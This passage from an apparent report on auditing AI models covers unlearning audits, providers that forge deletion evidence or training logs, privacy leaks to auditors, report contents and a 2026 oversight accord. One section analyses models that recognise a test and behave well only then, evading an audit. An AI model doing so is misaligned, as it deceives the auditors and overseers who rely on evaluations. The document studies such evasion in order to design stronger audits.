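An auditor can test some claims through an ordinary user account, but testing others requires the developer to retrain the model. The table lists the main audits in roughly increasing order of the access they need.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | Main cost | Who can run it on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of harmful answers | Queries | Grading the answers | Anyone with an account |
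| Change in behaviour after fine-tuning | Queries to both versions | Grading the answers | Outsiders, while both versions are available |
| Forgetting, judged by comparing two versions | The model before and after unlearning, and the forget set | Little computation | An auditor whom the developer admits |
| Resistance to fine-tuning | Weights | Many fine-tuning runs | Anyone if the weights are public, otherwise the developer or its contractor |
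| Relearning | Weights and a reference model | Pretraining the reference model | Usually only the developer |
| Differential privacy in one run | Canaries in the training data | One training run | The developer, or an auditor who supplies the canaries |
| Certified unlearning | Repeated training and unlearning | Dozens or hundreds of training runs | Only the developer, and rarely at full scale |

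An outsider who queries a closed model tests the whole online service, including any filters, and not the model alone.

Casper and colleagues note that open weights allow more outside testing, but the results may come too late. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. An audit of an open-weight model can therefore affect the release decision only if it finishes before the release.

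*Has Approximate Machine Unlearning been evaluated properly?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining without the forgotten data as the most stringent audit of an unlearning claim, but retraining defeats the purpose of unlearning. The method of Sarmasarkar and colleagues needs even more training. Wang and colleagues instead compare the answers of the original and unlearned models, without using practice models. *TAPE* (2025) also relies on the difference between the two models, so the auditor doesn't have to take part in the original training.

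Wang and colleagues also point out that an auditor and an attacker need to avoid different errors. Suppose an attack recognises 20 percent of the records a model remembers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. This is useful to an attacker who wants to identify a few records reliably, but an auditor who declared every unflagged record forgotten would be wrong about 80 percent of the remembered ones.

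### Providers that falsify the evidence

A provider that has promised to delete someone's data may prefer to keep its model as it is. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training on different datasets can produce the same model. The provider could therefore leave the weights unchanged and claim that they came from a dataset without that person's data.

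The provider could produce a training log to support this story. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) describes earlier work that forged such logs. The forger finds batches of retained data whose gradients are close to those of the batches containing the deleted record, and lists them in the log instead. The log then appears to show that training reached the final weights without using the record.

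Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a provider can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. Their argument rules out proving unlearning from a single set of weights. An auditor who can rerun the whole procedure many times could still catch a provider that does nothing, because the procedure would produce a different distribution of models from retraining. But the auditor would also have to know that the provider used the same procedure on the real model.

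Users can try to check themselves whether a provider has deleted their data by planting a backdoor. They add a trigger to the data before the provider trains on it, ask for the data's deletion, and test whether the model still responds to the trigger. A provider that discovers the trigger can train the model to ignore it while keeping everything else the model learned from the data.

A provider can also fake the changes that an auditor looks for. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that compares a model's answers before and after unlearning and treats a change as a sign of deletion. They produced such a change without any unlearning by fine-tuning the original model further on the example it was supposed to forget.

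The risk is greatest when the provider chooses the statistic and calculates it too. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that providers give users evidence of deletion by measuring how much less probable an answer has become:

$$G=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big[\ln p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\ln p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the set of tokens in the answer, and $p(y_t)$ is the probability a model gives to token $y_t$ after the question and the preceding tokens. The evidence is good if $G$ clearly separates the forget set from the retain set. On TOFU, $G$ mostly failed to separate them for three of the eleven unlearning methods they tested. They therefore trained those models further, with a penalty whenever $G$ on the forget set was below 6, the value at which the average token has become about 400 times less probable.

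In their full system, the original model still writes the answers. The system calculates $G$ for each draft, rejects drafts that score too high, and has the original model try again without the rejected draft's words. Tiwary and colleagues conclude that "evidence of deletion or auditability can be constructed by design". The system may hide the information from people who can only send queries, but the provider still holds and uses a model trained on the data. A high $G$ therefore cannot show that the provider has removed the data from its service.

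An auditor can make cheating harder by keeping the test prompts and the statistic secret until the developer has committed to a model. The developer can commit by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that would change if the weights did. Anyone who later downloads the model can use the hash to check that it is the one the auditor tested.

Unlearning can also fail when the provider is honest. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* introduces a stricter audit for language models and finds that the audit can still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence.

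### What an audit reveals about other people's data

The developer may also have reason to distrust the auditor. Tang and colleagues consider an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about which records remain in the training data. They argue that an auditor who can only query the model cannot reliably detect incomplete unlearning without learning something about those records.

In one setting, a provider calculates the correct unlearning update but may apply only a fraction η of it. The provider is honest if η is 1, dishonest if η is below 1, and applies none of the update if η is 0. The auditor sends $T$ queries and sees the model's output probabilities with random noise. The auditor can try to tell from the same answers whether η is below 1 and whether a particular record $z$ is in the retain set.

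Let $n$ be the number of training records, $g_z$ the gradient for the record, and $G_F$ the sum of the gradients for the forget set. Let $h_x$ describe how the answer to query $x$ changes with the weights. For a small update, and after an adjustment for the curvature of the loss, the two effects on the answer are approximately

$$\text{incomplete unlearning: } -\frac{1-\eta}{n}\,h_x\cdot G_F,\qquad \text{membership of } z:\ -\frac{1}{n}\,h_x\cdot g_z .$$

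The auditor controls only the query, and therefore $h_x$. If $g_z$ and $G_F$ point in similar directions, a query that is sensitive to incomplete unlearning will also be sensitive to the presence of $z$.

Let α be the probability that a dishonest provider passes the audit, and α′ the probability that an honest one fails. Let β be the auditor's advantage in guessing membership, meaning the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Tang and colleagues prove that

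$$\beta\;\ge\;\min(\kappa,1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha')-\text{error terms},\qquad \kappa=\frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\lVert g_z\rVert}{\lVert G_F\rVert},$$

where ρ measures the alignment of the two gradients, from −1 to 1. If κ is 0.25 and both error rates are 10 percent, the advantage is at least 0.2, before subtracting the error terms. The factor 1 − η appears because a provider that skips only a small part of the update is harder to catch, so the auditor needs more queries, and each of them can reveal something about $z$.

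The proof assumes a convex loss and a particular one-step unlearning method. It also assumes that the auditor does not design the queries to avoid learning about $z$. Tang and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that an auditor would need to know the retained records to avoid all of them.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's general claim. One of the error terms is a constant times $1/n$, and the effect of a single record also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so more training data does not make that error term negligible by comparison. The paper's formulas imply that the bound can be above zero only if the constant is less than about 0.4, and the theorem does not specify its value.

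The experiments are better evidence that the leak exists. On a small artificial dataset with four classes, most retained records had gradients almost unrelated to those of the forget set, so an audit would reveal little about them. A few were much more exposed. For forget sets of up to a tenth of the data, Tang and colleagues put the advantage for the worst-affected record at no less than $0.2(1-\alpha-\alpha')$. The leak shrank as the forget set grew.

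They found the same pattern in neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Ten randomly chosen queries were enough to catch a provider that had done only a tenth of the unlearning. More queries made the audit more accurate, but also made it easier to guess which records remained. This leak was worse when the forget set came from a single class of images, because retained images from that class resembled the forgotten ones.

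Giving the auditor both versions of the model can increase the privacy risk to retained data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that querying the models from before and after unlearning reveals more about retained data than querying either one alone. The methods in Wang and colleagues and in *TAPE* require both versions. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) argues that an audit should measure the privacy risk to retained records as well as unlearned ones, and finds that most existing unlearning algorithms do not protect them satisfactorily.

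None of the remedies that Tang and colleagues consider solves the problem alone. Training with differential privacy limits what the auditor can learn about any record, but it also makes incomplete unlearning harder to detect. Adding noise to the answers has the same drawback, and an auditor can overcome the noise with more queries. A cryptographic proof can show, without revealing the data, that the provider ran a stated program, but Tang and colleagues warn that dishonest providers can get around such schemes. They suggest combining these measures and leave how to design a secure and private audit as an open problem.

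### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better in an audit than in ordinary use. An audit that finds no harmful answers is therefore much weaker evidence for the developer's claim, though a harmful answer still counts against it.

How much test recognition weakens an audit depends on whether the model recognises individual prompts or the whole audit. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises each prompt independently with probability one half, its harmful-answer rate in the audit falls to 0.5 percent, and the auditor can compensate by doubling the number of prompts.

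Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model recognises the audit at the start and behaves perfectly throughout. The probability of $n$ clean answers is then

$$0.2+0.8\times 0.99^n .$$

If an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of detecting the audit and then behaving safely throughout, its chance of passing with 299 prompts is 24 percent instead of 5 percent. Adding prompts never lowers that chance below 20 percent, because the trials are no longer independent. They all depend on whether the model detected the audit.

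Kaur explains this limit by noting that if the model chooses one policy for the whole evaluation, its answers can carry no more information about its safety than that policy does. In the example, even a million clean answers would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of five, or 2.3 bits, which is less information than a single failure of a discriminating attack can provide.

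An auditor can reduce the risk that a model recognises the audit and changes its behaviour by using prompts that closely resemble real use, or by running several audits that look different from one another. Running several audits helps only if a model that recognises one may still miss the others. The positive controls should include models trained to behave well when they detect a test.

### What a report should contain

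Readers can judge an audit only if its report covers what the auditor planned, what happened, and what the audit could have missed. The table lists what a good report contains, in order, with example entries for an invented audit of a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | After up to 1,000 updates of fine-tuning, the model answers at most 10 percent of a bank of hazardous chemistry questions correctly and usably. |
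| Threat model | The attacker has the weights, public scientific papers and enough computing for the updates, but no expert help. |
| Null hypothesis | The claim is true for every attack in three listed families. |
| Adversary and budget | The auditor tries 40 settings for each of the three kinds of fine-tuning and chooses the best using 200 search questions. |
| Reference model | A model of the same size, trained on filtered data, answers 20 of 400 test questions after its own search. |
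| Positive controls | Six models know the material but hide it. The audit rejects the claim for all six. |
| Planned sample | The auditor uses 400 new questions on unrelated topics, rejects the claim at 51 or more correct answers, and certifies it against these attacks at 29 or fewer. |
| Result | The model answers 31 questions, or 7.8 percent. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit is 10.3 percent. |
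| Smallest violation detectable | The audit has 80 percent power if the true rate after the chosen attack is 14 percent. |
| Attacks not tried | The auditor did not try reinforcement learning, merging with other models, supplying documents in the prompt, or rewriting the weights before fine-tuning. |

After this audit, the developer can say that an outside auditor failed to refute the claim, but not that the auditor confirmed it. If the true rate after the chosen attack were 12 percent, the claim would be false, but the audit would fail to reject it about two times in three.

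The attack raised the reference model's score to only 5 percent, so fine-tuning does not simply teach any model the answers. The audit detected all six controls, which shows with 95 percent confidence that it detects more than 61 percent of such models. This rules out a useless attack, but six controls are too few to show that the audit is highly reliable.

Running the search separately on the tested model, the reference and the six controls takes 960 fine-tuning runs. At the speed of the main attack in *Deep Ignorance*, 1,000 updates take about 3.4 hours on one graphics processor, so the whole audit needs about 3,300 processor-hours. The audit also needs a suitable reference model, which would take far more computing if the developer had to train one specially.

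The auditor should write the first seven entries before seeing any test results, apart from the reference and control scores. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the auditor changed the threshold or stopped early because of the data.

### Outside audits under the White House accord

Six companies will soon have to decide what to ask of an outside auditor. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

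- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from accessing systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

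The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The auditor may therefore start work before there are any standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could publish a model's weights before its auditor reaches a conclusion.

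The reported terms do not require a stated adversary, a maximum error rate or a minimum statistical power. An auditor could meet them with a few easy tests that nearly any control would pass. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Mascellino reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

The companies and their auditors could still adopt stricter terms themselves. Suppose a company says its monitoring catches at least 95 percent of a model's attempts to access systems without permission. The auditor could plant attempts of many kinds, drawn at random from a stated list, without telling the monitoring team. If the monitoring caught all of the first 59, the auditor could certify the claim for that list with 95 percent confidence.
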